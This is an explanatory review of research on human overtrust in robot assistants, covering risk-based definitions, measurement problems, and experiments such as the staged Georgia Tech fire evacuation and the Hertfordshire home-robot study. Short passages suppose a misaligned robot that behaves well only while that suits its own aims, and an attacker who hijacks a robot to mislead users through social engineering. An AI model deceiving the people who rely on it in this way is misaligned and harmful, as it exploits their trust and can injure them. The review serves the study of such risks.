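# Human overtrust in robot assistants and the harm a hijacked or misaligned robot can do through it

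## What overtrust in a robot means and how it is measured

Overtrust in a robot means relying on it more than its reliability or honesty warrants. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot announces that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medicine, while the user remembers the time as 5 PM. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 viewers chose to take the medicine at 4.

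That number may reflect too much trust, but it isn't enough on its own to show that. Distinguishing some terms that people often use interchangeably helps explain why.

An embodied assistant is an AI system that helps people through a physical machine sharing their space, such as a guide robot, a home robot or a humanoid. Compliance is doing what the robot says or asks, which observers can see, while trust is a mental state and harder to measure. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines trust as a person's belief that the robot will act to reduce the risk the person takes by relying on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an older and still standard account, treats trust as an attitude that guides how far people rely on a machine. Wagner and colleagues preferred "belief" because game theory already uses beliefs as the evidence from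 which one player estimates what another will probably do.

People overtrust a robot when they underestimate how likely it is to fail or deceive them, how bad the consequences would be, or both. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the robot's reliability, so that people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues report in *Overtrusting robots* that a workshop of lawyers, philosophers and engineers found overtrust hard to define, and that one participant thought the concept strange because it implies that trust can exceed the desirable level. They eventually defined it as a gap between what people expect of a machine and what it can do.

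Automation bias, a related concept, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contradicting information, even when that information is correct. For example, a user might correctly remember that their medicine is due at 5 PM but take it at 4 because the robot said so. Complacency is a separate problem in which the user stops checking the robot, so they don't notice if it fails to remind them one evening.

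A robot can give the wrong time because it is faulty, hijacked or misaligned. A faulty robot has a bug, a bad clock or a mistaken entry in its schedule, and nobody intended the error. With a hijacked robot, an unauthorized person controls or alters what it does or says, and makes the time wrong on purpose. A misaligned robot's own AI model pursues something other than what its users and makers want, without any outside attacker. "Compromised" covers both hijacked and misaligned robots. The user hears the same sentence in the same voice in every case. Viewers of the medication video mostly blamed the user's memory, a malfunction or somebody changing the settings, and only one of the 176 named poor password security as the most likely cause.

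Users can learn less from experience about a hijacked or misaligned robot than about one with accidental faults. Accidental faults tend to occur at some rate, so an attentive user can estimate how often the robot gets things wrong. A year of good behaviour is much weaker evidence about a robot that someone hijacked this morning, or about one whose model behaves well only while that suits its own aims.

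Nearly all the evidence below comes from studies of trust in machines that make mistakes. None of these experiments used a robot that an attacker had taken over, and several used AI advice on a screen instead of a robot.

### Loss, probability and accepted risk

Wagner and colleagues take their arithmetic from decision theory. The risk of relying on a robot is the loss a person suffers if the robot betrays their trust, multiplied by the probability that it will:

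risk = loss × probability of betrayal

"Betrayal" here includes an innocent malfunction. The loss is the difference between the outcome if trust is kept and the outcome if it is betrayed. If the robot could let the person down in several ways, the risk is the sum of the products. The person then compares this risk with how much risk of that kind they will accept at that moment. Overtrust is possible because the person decides using only their own estimates, which may differ from the true figures.

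Not every dealing with a robot calls for trust. Wagner and colleagues require that the result of relying on the robot depends on what the robot does, and that the result of declining is about the same whatever it does. The outcomes must also fall in a particular order:

outcome with trust kept > outcome of not trusting > outcome with trust betrayed

Finally, the person must act before knowing what the robot will do, and must think the robot is likely enough to do what they are relying on it to do. These conditions match how people ordinarily use the word "trust" fairly well. When 128 people read short stories and said whether a character's choice showed trust, 93% of their answers agreed with the theory for stories that met the conditions, but only 66% did for stories that broke them. People therefore sometimes see trust even when the conditions aren't met.

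A person who sees no alternative to following a robot isn't trusting it in this sense, even if they do everything it directs. Wagner and colleagues question whether participants in their own staged fire evacuation were trusting the robot, since many never noticed the exit sign.

An example with invented numbers shows how these ideas apply. A woman's robot tells her that a pill is due, but she has a feeling she already took it. She can swallow the pill or spend twenty minutes on the phone to a pharmacist who has her records. On a scale of 0 to 100, taking the pill when the robot is right scores 100. Phoning scores 90 whether the robot is right or not, since the pharmacist sorts out the dose and the only drawback is the wait. Taking the pill when the robot is wrong scores 0, because it means a double dose and a night in hospital. The scores are in the required order (100 > 90 > 0), so the situation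 calls for trust. The loss from betrayal is 100 points. Suppose she accepts a risk of up to 10 points, because she would lose 10 points by phoning.

Suppose the robot gets one such reminder in five wrong. The true risk is 100 × 0.2 = 20 points, twice what she accepts, so she should phone. But she underestimates the probability of an error, believing it to be one in twenty, so she puts the risk at 100 × 0.05 = 5 points and takes the pill.

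If she instead knows the correct probability but believes that a double dose causes nothing worse than a bad headache, a loss of 40 points, her estimate is 40 × 0.2 = 8 points, and she still takes the pill. She has misjudged the medicine rather than the robot, so telling her how often the robot errs would not help her.

Neither a bad result nor a risky choice proves overtrust. If the robot really errs one time in twenty, then 5 points is the correct figure and taking the pill is reasonable, even if the pill puts her in hospital. A neighbour who accepts a risk of 25 points could know every true figure and take the pill without overtrusting the robot.

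### Trust that the robot will not deceive

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) covers a different situation, in which the robot is the intruder. In the experiment, a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, meaning that a hidden person drove a robot that participants could take to be autonomous. The paper defines overtrust as the belief that the robot will not act deceptively or put the person at risk. Taken literally, this would count any confidence in an honest robot as overtrust, but the abstract adds that the belief is unfounded.

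The risk formula already covers deception, since the probability of betrayal includes deliberate as well as accidental betrayal. But people estimate that probability from experience, which can mislead them once an attacker controls the robot. The woman with the pills may have lived with her robot for a year and correctly learned that it errs one time in twenty. If an attacker then takes it over and chooses the evening and the pill, the chance that this particular instruction is wrong might be 0.9. The risk would then be 90 points, while she still estimates it at 5. Her trust was calibrated the day before and is now severe overtrust, even though her estimate has not changed.

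A definition of overtrust that mentions only failure leads users to ask how often the robot makes mistakes. With a hijacked robot, users also need to ask who might want them to make a mistake. The attacker in this case uses social engineering through the robot, which means manipulating people into giving access or information, or into taking an action, instead of breaking technical defences.

Aroyo and colleagues distinguish trust in the quality of a robot's information from trust in its physical abilities. A user may be right to trust the robot to carry a tray without spilling but wrong to believe what it says about the medicine. Trust in information depends partly on the sender's intentions, and in a hijacked robot the sender is not who the user thinks it is. They also cite a classification of robot deception into three types. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, seem to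 have feelings or abilities it lacks, or conceal something it does have. Giving a false medication time would be deception about the outside world, and a camera that records while it appears to be off would be a concealed ability.

### Watching people and asking them

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts trust measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Robot experiments mostly use questionnaires, observed behaviour or both. Booth and colleagues found that researchers in their field disagreed over whether questionnaire answers or behaviour should count as trust, so they recorded both.

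Trust questionnaires measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established ones. One includes an item on what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the other includes an item on whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy. The reliability item is close to a question about the probability in the risk formula, but neither item covers the size of the loss.

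Behaviour, by contrast, is easy to record but hard to interpret. Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry to the dormitory as overtrust, although their definition describes a belief. They therefore counted a student who thought the robot might be dangerous but held the door anyway the same as a student who suspected nothing.

The choice between the two kinds of measure matters because they are only loosely related. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the correlation between how much people trust automation and how much they depend on it is, on average, quite low. In the dormitory study, the correlation between helping the robot and a one-to-five rating of trust in autonomous systems generally was 0.38, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with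 Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI advice without a robot, found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the advice and how much they actually followed it, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in following unexplained. In the medication study, people who sided with the robot gave it slightly higher trust scores than people who sided with the user's memory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

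People can follow a robot for reasons other than trust. Wagner and colleagues ran an online maze study in which a robot offered to guide people to the exit, with a bonus of up to a dollar for speed. After the robot guided them badly, people tended to report less trust but still follow it into the next maze. Their comments suggest they thought a poor guide was better than none. Following a robot can also affect how much trust people report. After the staged evacuation, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, which suggests that they inferred their trust from what they had just done. A questionnaire given afterwards may therefore add little to what their behaviour already showed.

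Researchers also have trouble making the loss real, because ethics boards limit the danger they can expose anyone to. The stakes are usually imaginary or small sums of money. In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), for instance, 110 people watched videos and imagined going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their pet. A person's willingness to follow a robot when nothing is at stake shows very little about how they would weigh a serious loss.

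### Right advice and wrong advice

Even a completely accurate record of behaviour can mislead if it consists of a single number. In another invented example, two groups each get 100 instructions from the same robot. The robot is right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and each group follows 80 of the instructions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
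| Right advice, rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Wrong advice, followed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All advice, followed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

An experimenter who reported only the bottom row would conclude that the groups trust the robot equally. Group A can mostly tell when the robot is wrong, but Group B follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, so its members gain nothing from their own knowledge. The evidence for overtrust comes from comparing the rate in the third row with the rate in the first. The 113 people who chose 4 PM can't be included in the table because Wang and colleagues never established which time was correct.

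This point is well established in research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that neither trust scores nor rates of agreement show whether people rely on an AI system appropriately. In this literature, over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms describe behaviour, so an experimenter can count cases of over-reliance. Overtrust is one possible explanation for those cases, but Group B might also be in a hurry. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people accept what a machine offers.

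People sometimes agree with a machine because they had already reached the same answer. To separate agreement from influence, experimenters have to record each person's decision before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. The informative cases are those where the person and the machine disagree at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts out right, gets wrong advice and switches. This is simple to measure when the advice appears on a screen, but harder with a robot in a smoky corridor, because people don't stop to record which way they would have gone without it.

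Reporting how often people follow right advice separately from how often they override wrong advice can change what a result means. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another study of AI advice without a robot, adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. The improvement came from people following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

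## The case that people follow robots too readily

The best-known evidence that people follow a physical robot when they should not comes from a fake fire that the roboticists Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner staged in an office building at the Georgia Institute of Technology. With the ethicist Jason Borenstein, they have since argued that people do what a robot tells them at very high rates, and that watching it fail does surprisingly little to stop them. In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still held that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. The claim about failure is more worrying, because a faulty robot can keep misleading people who still follow it after a bad mistake.

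Their experiments are evidence about overtrust, not about compromised robots.

### The office fire

Robinette's team wanted robots to lead people out of burning buildings, and they worried that people wouldn't follow. Evacuations often go badly because people don't move. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began following the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Those who do leave tend to head for the door they came in by. "We thought that there wouldn't be enough trust," Robinette said (Ubergizmo, 2016). The team's online simulations supported this expectation, since people who had seen a robot take a bad route were much less willing to follow it in an emergency.

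Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, moved the test into a real building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure most fully. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, driven by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer, usually a college student, to a conference room. In the main experiment, the robot went straight to the room for half of the volunteers, but for the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

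The volunteer then shut the conference room door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody had mentioned a fire. The researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke, lit up with red LEDs, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had entered through was in a different direction and was marked with exit signs.

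All 26 people followed the robot, 13 after it had taken a direct route and 13 after a roundabout one. Most of the second group said afterwards that they had recognised the roundabout route as a mistake, but followed the robot anyway.

The figure of 26 out of 26 leaves out some participants. According to Ubergizmo, 30 people took part, but the team excluded two for unrelated reasons and two more stayed in the conference room. Counting the two who stayed as not following the robot would give 26 of 28, or 93%.

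Thirteen people is also a small sample for concluding that failure makes no difference. If 80% of people would follow the robot after a bad tour, all thirteen would still follow about one time in eighteen, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of trust. It is very unlikely to have missed a loss as large as in one of the team's online emergencies, where following fell by half after a single failure. If only half of the people in the real corridor had been willing to follow, all thirteen would have followed in about one in 8,000 experiments.

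People also usually leave the way they came in, so the robot probably changed their behavior when it led them all to an unfamiliar back exit. But that exit was a real way out, and following the robot there was not clearly a mistake. To test whether people would follow a robot that was obviously unfit to guide them, the team needed harsher conditions.

### Broken robots and a dark room

The researchers ran three further versions of the experiment with 16 more volunteers. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* labels these versions Broken Robot, Immobilized Robot and Incorrect Guidance. For several volunteers the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. When the alarm sounded, the same robot gave them directions.

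In the Incorrect Guidance condition, the robot responded to the emergency by pointing to a dark room with furniture across the doorway and no visible way out. Gizmodo Australia reported that, of the six people in this condition, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two turned round and left by the emergency exit.

| Version | People | What they did after the alarm |
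|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the conference room | 13 | All 13 followed |
| Roundabout route to the conference room | 13 | All 13 followed |
| Broken Robot | 5 | All 5 followed or stood by the robot |
| Immobilized Robot | 5 | All 5 followed or stood by the robot |
| Incorrect Guidance (dark room) | 6 | 2 went in, 2 stood by the robot, 2 left by the emergency exit |

All ten people with a broken or immobilised robot must have either gone where it pointed or stayed next to it. This follows from totals that the team published later. Wagner and colleagues report that 13 of 13 people followed the robot when it had not failed, and that 27 of 29 "followed or stood by" it when it had, which makes 40 of 42, or 95%. The 29 were the 13 people who got the roundabout tour and all 16 from the extra versions. The only two who neither followed nor stood by the robot were the two who walked out of the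 dark-room test.

Staying next to a robot in a burning building may be as dangerous as following it into a dead end, so it may make sense to count both as a safety problem. But standing still is weaker evidence of trust, because the person may be confused or waiting for the robot to do something more sensible. If the two people known to have stood still are not counted as followers, at most 38 of the 42 (90%) went where the robot pointed, and at most 25 of the 29 (86%) did so after a failure.

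Only the dark room tested whether people would obey a plainly wrong instruction, and it had six participants. Robinette and colleagues wrote that the majority did not choose to leave safely by the way they had come in, but that majority was four people, two of whom never entered the room. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. Georgia Tech Research Institute reported that participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

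A mistake made a few minutes earlier therefore seems to have had very little effect on whether people followed the robot, while a glaring mistake during the emergency had some. That is still a serious problem, because bad guidance in a real fire will often look fine. For example, a corridor that ends in a locked door looks like any other from the far end. For the six participants, the dark-room test was also hard to tell apart from a hijacking, because an unseen person was using a machine with an official-looking sign to send them the wrong way.

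### Why people followed

Most participants said afterwards that they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because they thought nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. Those beliefs are understandable. A building's owner might well give an evacuation robot a map, a link to the smoke detectors and the location of the fire, none of which a visitor has. The mistake is to assume that a particular robot has them. Wagner told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they really do and never have faults.

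The researchers suspected that, under the pressure of the alarm, people had also come to see the robot as an authority figure. It looked official, and nothing else in the corridor offered directions.

Wagner and colleagues later offered several explanations for why the robot's early failure had so little effect. Participants may have seen no connection between the robot getting lost on the way to a meeting and its directions in a fire. They might have thought that a robot with poor steering could still have a good floor plan. Or they may not have considered the robot's record at all. Earlier research suggests that people under the stress of an emergency become passive and accept most instructions. They may also fix on the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot was pointing to. Some participants said they never felt in danger, so the staged fire may not have been a good substitute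 for a real one.

The explanations call for different remedies. If people believe the robot has better information, telling them what it knows might change their minds. If they aren't deliberating, a warning they heard ten minutes earlier that the robot is unreliable probably won't help. The experimenter told some people outright that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it or stayed with it.

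The reasons participants gave for their actions may be unreliable. Wagner reports that recordings of where people moved in the simulations often conflicted with what they said about their behaviour.

The argument that people follow robots too readily depends only partly on why they follow. A person who follows a robot without considering any alternative ends up in the same dark room as someone who trusts it completely. Unthinking compliance is arguably worse, since a robot's bad reputation doesn't protect people who never stop to consider it.

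Wagner, from the same research group, recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, with police-style beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands, because hesitation kills people in fires. But people who obey a robot quickly will also do so when it is wrong. Wagner's first principle for these robots is therefore that they do no harm. They must not mistakenly direct people towards danger, and nobody should deploy a shoddy one on the grounds that it is better than nothing.

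### A longer way out

Wagner continued the evacuation work on a larger scale after moving to Pennsylvania State University. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) put 112 people through a staged emergency, some alone and some in groups. A smoke alarm went off without warning, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% of people followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so it probably leaves out a few participants.

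*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), by the same team, describes one part of this work in detail. Fourteen people aged 20 to 65 each received $50 for what they understood to be an experiment involving a robot. The robot, again under remote control, led each participant to a room with cubicles and gestured towards a seat, where the participant sat down to read a paper. Four minutes later an experimenter set off the smoke alarms. The robot turned to the door, gestured forward with its arms, and led the way to an exit the participant had never used, which was further away than the entrance. Twelve of the fourteen followed it.

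This robot's guidance was sound. Both exits worked and had signs, the participants had no particular reason to choose one over the other, and following the robot meant only a slightly longer walk. The experiment therefore measured only how often people follow good advice. It shows that the very high compliance with a robot guide among 26 people at Georgia Tech was not a fluke, but not that anyone in this experiment would have followed the robot somewhere they shouldn't.

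Researchers outside this group have produced less evidence, and their results are less striking. As of 2021, Wagner knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot on people in an evacuation experiment. In that experiment, which Boukas and colleagues published in 2015, about 12% of the evacuees followed the robot. The gap between 12% and 95% is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that near-total compliance depends heavily on the situation.

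What other people are doing may affect whether someone follows a robot. Wagner describes an online simulation in which a robot offered to lead people out of an office building. With no earlier mistake and nobody else in sight, 75% followed. An earlier mistake by the robot reduced this to 60%, and a crowd running the other way reduced it to 45%. With both, fewer than 12% followed. The participants were sitting at computers and in no danger, and the team's physical experiments have confirmed its simulations only in part. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a crowd gives people competing advice that is hard to miss. People in the smoky hallway at Georgia Tech had a robot with a poor record, an exit sign that few of them noticed, and nobody to copy.

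### Odd requests in a friend's house

Emergencies are unusual, and a home robot will mostly make small requests when nothing urgent is happening. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether people comply with such requests, using a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research.

A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, describes the set-up. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so the friend's robot received them. For some participants, the robot carried out their choices correctly and moved smoothly to its destination. For the others, it carried out a choice incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way.

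After the participants had seen how competent the robot was, it made four strange requests. It asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters on the dining table and to pour orange juice into a plant. It also invited them to pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, then gave them the password to log in to the friend's account.

Most participants did as the robot asked, whether or not it had been faulty. Those who had the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy but complied at about the same rate as everyone else. In the office fire experiment, too, people thought less of the robot after it made a mistake but still followed it. However, Salem and colleagues had only forty participants in two groups, so they could have missed a moderate difference in compliance.

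The nature of the request did change people's behaviour. Salem and colleagues found that whether people could undo an action significantly influenced their willingness to carry it out. People could retrieve a letter from the bin, for example, but not juice poured into a plant pot.

People in this experiment paid attention to what the robot was asking for and largely disregarded how well it had been working. Two later summaries of the experiment sound contradictory, but both are fair because they concern different results. Wagner and colleagues cite it as showing that participants completed an odd request from a robot despite its previous errors. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, adds that people were less likely to cooperate when a task was irrevocable or possibly harmful.

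The participants evidently used some judgement, which is a problem for the view that people simply obey robots. It is less of a problem for the view that people overtrust them, because someone who judges each request by how bad it looks can still be led into doing harm by requests that look harmless. Logging into a friend's computer to find a recipe looks harmless enough, but it breached the friend's privacy.

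When Salem and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions, 26 of the 40 gave answers the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning that they had just followed instructions. One wrote that the request seemed odd but that they "did not question the decision". Six people expressed regret. Eight said that they had complied because it was an experiment or that they wouldn't normally act this way, and the researchers suspect the true number was higher because they never asked directly. A few participants brought up Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they thought were electric shocks on a scientist's orders. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, in which case they were obeying a person.

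The participants could also have been trusting the friend. A guest whose host's robot says to throw out the post could reasonably suppose that the host wants it thrown out, and might do the same if a note on the fridge said to. On that reading, the participants complied because they thought the robot was passing on a message from someone with the right to decide, not because they thought it was clever or reliable, and a few wrong turns in the living room wouldn't change that. One participant seems to have trusted the people behind the robot in this way, saying that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately".

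### Children, kitchens and longer acquaintance

Borenstein, Howard and Wagner have extended the argument to medical robots, using a survey instead of an experiment. They asked parents of children with mobility impairments about robotic exoskeletons, which are powered frames that a patient wears. The children were about nine years old on average. Wagner reports that 55% of parents expected their child to climb, jump or run with the device, activities that the researchers consider high-risk, and 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle risky situations. The researchers present both figures as signs of overtrust, but the second seems to be about confidence in the child. The first is better evidence because it concerns what parents think the machine is for. However, the parents were only predicting what would happen, and some might have been more careful once their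 child was using the device.

Follow-up studies with physical robots have been small. Kannan and colleagues, students at Carnegie Mellon University, repeated a simplified form of the Salem experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, and added a version in which the robot began badly and then got something right. Participants asked it to bring them soap, a water bottle and an apple, and then asked where each item belonged. The faulty robot told them, for example, to put the soap in the fridge. People complied with the faulty robot about as often as with the correct one, which agrees with the original result. But people with the faultier robots hesitated more, especially over putting a full bottle of dish soap in the trash, and often looked to the researchers for confirmation.

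Illness and a holiday reduced the number of participants, and the averages in the paper would fit groups of only three people, so the agreement on compliance is weak evidence. The glances at the researchers are more interesting because they suggest that some people go along with a strange request in a laboratory because a responsible human is nearby and hasn't objected. The guests in the Hertfordshire house may have been reassured by the thought of researchers somewhere in the background, even though none were in sight.

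These experiments all measured people's first meeting with a robot, which lasted minutes. *Understanding the effects of robots' errors on people's trust in HRI* (2024) includes a study of human-robot interaction (HRI) in which six people dealt with a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning and when their consequences were severe. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests why the bad tour in the office fire experiment had so little effect. The mistake came at the very beginning, when it should have done the most damage, but it only made participants walk in circles for a short time. Fewer people might have followed the robot when the alarm went off if its first mistake had hurt someone or lost them something they valued.

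## The case that the experiments overstate overtrust

People followed the robot through the smoke at Georgia Tech, but there is dispute over whether they trusted it too much. The researchers raised several of the doubts themselves. The evidence here concerns only overtrust and involves no compromised machine, except for one study in which researchers told an AI assistant to mislead people.

### Staged danger

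One weakness of a fake fire is that people may know it is fake. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told volunteers that the study was testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. A student who then finds smoke outside the door might well conclude that the smoke is part of the test. Wagner and colleagues report that several participants explained away the risk this way. Someone who believes there is no fire loses nothing by walking to the wrong door, so they can't be underestimating the loss.

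The team replies that participants followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment seemed realistic. This supports the team's case, because people who believed in the fire followed too. But people who have just walked out unharmed are poor judges of how frightened they were a few minutes earlier.

Roads provide better evidence, because the danger is real. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while the person in the driver's seat was watching television on a phone. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road, has a much longer record. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable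 misuse by drivers apparently played a role. The agency concluded that Tesla's weak checks on drivers' attention had left a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. That description matches one definition of overtrust almost word for word. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen those checks. The agency then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software were still crashing.

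So people can rely too much on a machine even when the danger is real. But crashes are weak evidence of how common this is, since attentive drivers rarely crash. Drivers who stop watching the road have also usually grown complacent over many good trips, which is different from following a machine's instructions. The Georgia Tech volunteers followed a robot they had known for a few minutes, and some of them had watched it go round in circles.

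### Obeying the experimenter

Participants who followed the robot may have been obeying the researchers. The team told The Christian Science Monitor that people might have followed it to be polite, or because they thought they had to do so to complete the experiment.

Washburn and colleagues connect this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology. In a 1966 experiment, researchers asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Women who had answered a short telephone survey three days earlier were twice as likely to agree. Volunteering for a robot study may, like answering the survey, make it easier for a person to say yes again.

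Their own experiment is an awkward test of this idea. Students in a university library agreed to follow a delivery robot, which a hidden person was driving, and drop off packages at three stops. On one route the last stop was an emergency exit. Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited there for a minute. One student pointed out that an Amazon driver wouldn't open someone's door either. When the robot nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought the robot was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it.

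Nobody opened the door, which suggests that agreeing to take part doesn't make people do whatever a robot asks. However, the robot only beeped, and the students weren't sure what it was asking for. In a separate test, people didn't realise that the robot needed a door opened until it asked aloud. The experiment therefore shows that people don't act on a guess that a robot is making a risky request, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the robot had asked outright.

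A more informative stop on the routes was outside a common room that might have been private. Of eleven students who were alone with unlabelled packages, nine left the package on the floor outside. When the packages had labels, five of seven students went in. The numbers are tiny, but people seem to have wanted some reason to think they were allowed inside, and the robot's stopping there wasn't enough.

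Even if participants obeyed the robot because of the researchers' authority, the same thing could happen outside the laboratory, where robots also belong to someone. An evacuation robot in an office has the authority of whoever runs the building, much as the one at Georgia Tech had the researchers'. If people obey a robot because of its owner, they will keep obeying it after the owner has lost control of it. But the experiments would then have measured obedience to an institution, which isn't the same as overestimating a machine.

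### Doors that nobody noticed

Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of the participants in the office fire noticed the doorway they had entered through. The rest may have taken the only way out they saw, which wouldn't count as trust.

Washburn's team tried to reproduce this failure to notice exits in the library by stopping people near an emergency exit and checking whether they had noticed it. Half had, but when the robot was more engaging, none had. A robot that distracts people from an exit sign is dangerous whatever they believe about the robot, so the safety concern remains. But a flashing arrow might distract them just as much, in which case the problem has little to do with robots.

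The questionnaire answers are easier to discount, since Wagner and colleagues think that the 81% who said that following the robot meant they trusted it were reasoning backwards from what they had done. In the team's earlier online work, some pilot participants felt that disagreeing with "I trusted the robot" amounted to declaring active distrust, so the team added the option "Trust was not involved in my decision". Discounting the 81% doesn't affect the record of where people walked, but the claim of overtrust in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* then rests on that record alone.

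The complaint about small samples matters most for the dark room, which two of six people entered. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, so the most alarming claim, that people will follow a robot somewhere plainly wrong, has the least evidence.

### When following is sensible

Even a fully informed sceptic might have followed the robot to the back exit. The Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, so leading them to an unfamiliar door is part of what an evacuation guide is for. An exit sign also shows only where a door is, not whether fire is blocking the way.

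Following the robot could be reasonable even after a bad tour, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a visitor at first expects the robot to send her the wrong way one time in twenty. After watching it circle in the wrong room, she raises that to one in five. Because of the smoke, she also thinks there is a one in three chance that the fire is between her and the entrance. She should still follow the robot, since that is the smaller risk. Her trust has fallen a great deal, but an observer who counts only whether she followed would record no change.

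This defence works well for the back exit but badly for the dark room, because furniture across a doorway is strong evidence that nobody should go through it. It also doesn't easily explain why people stayed with a robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. The researchers worried that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after it had failed at a related task. Someone who relies on the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on the side of a machine and ignores everything else about it isn't weighing one risk against another.

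### The online mazes

The same team reported contrary results in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), based on two online experiments with 106 and 129 participants. Each participant had to find the exit of a simulated office maze twice, and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, a circuitous one took 90 seconds, and a third went straight to a corner with no exit and stopped. The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, though participants didn't know this in advance.

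In one version of the experiment, people were paid about two dollars, plus up to a dollar extra for speed. In the other, they imagined an emergency that they would survive only if they got out in time. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly. The number of people who chose to follow it fell by 50% in the emergency version but by only 30% in the bonus version. People in the emergency version were also 15.1% less likely to use the robot in the first place.

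Some people who distrusted the robot still used it, and Wagner and colleagues inferred from their comments that a poor guide seemed better than none. This happened more with the bonus, probably because a robot that takes 90 seconds to get people out is still useful when the worst outcome is losing part of a dollar, but useless to someone who believes they have 30 seconds to live. When the researchers asked a subset of participants what motivated them, only 53% named the bonus, while 24% wanted to finish the study quickly and 23% were mainly enjoying themselves.

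The maze experiments also give sceptics a reason for caution, because the 53% fall in trust followed a failure that people could recognise. In pilot studies, Robinette and colleagues tried other kinds of failure but had to drop them because people kept going without realising that the robot had failed. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall close to the exit, and people didn't understand what was wrong.

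A later online version resembled the office fire much more closely. A robot met each person at the entrance of a simulated building and got lost on the way to a meeting. When an emergency followed, it offered to lead them out. People again trusted and followed this robot far less than one that had taken the direct route. The researchers tried to recreate this experiment physically and expected the same result, but they got the opposite.

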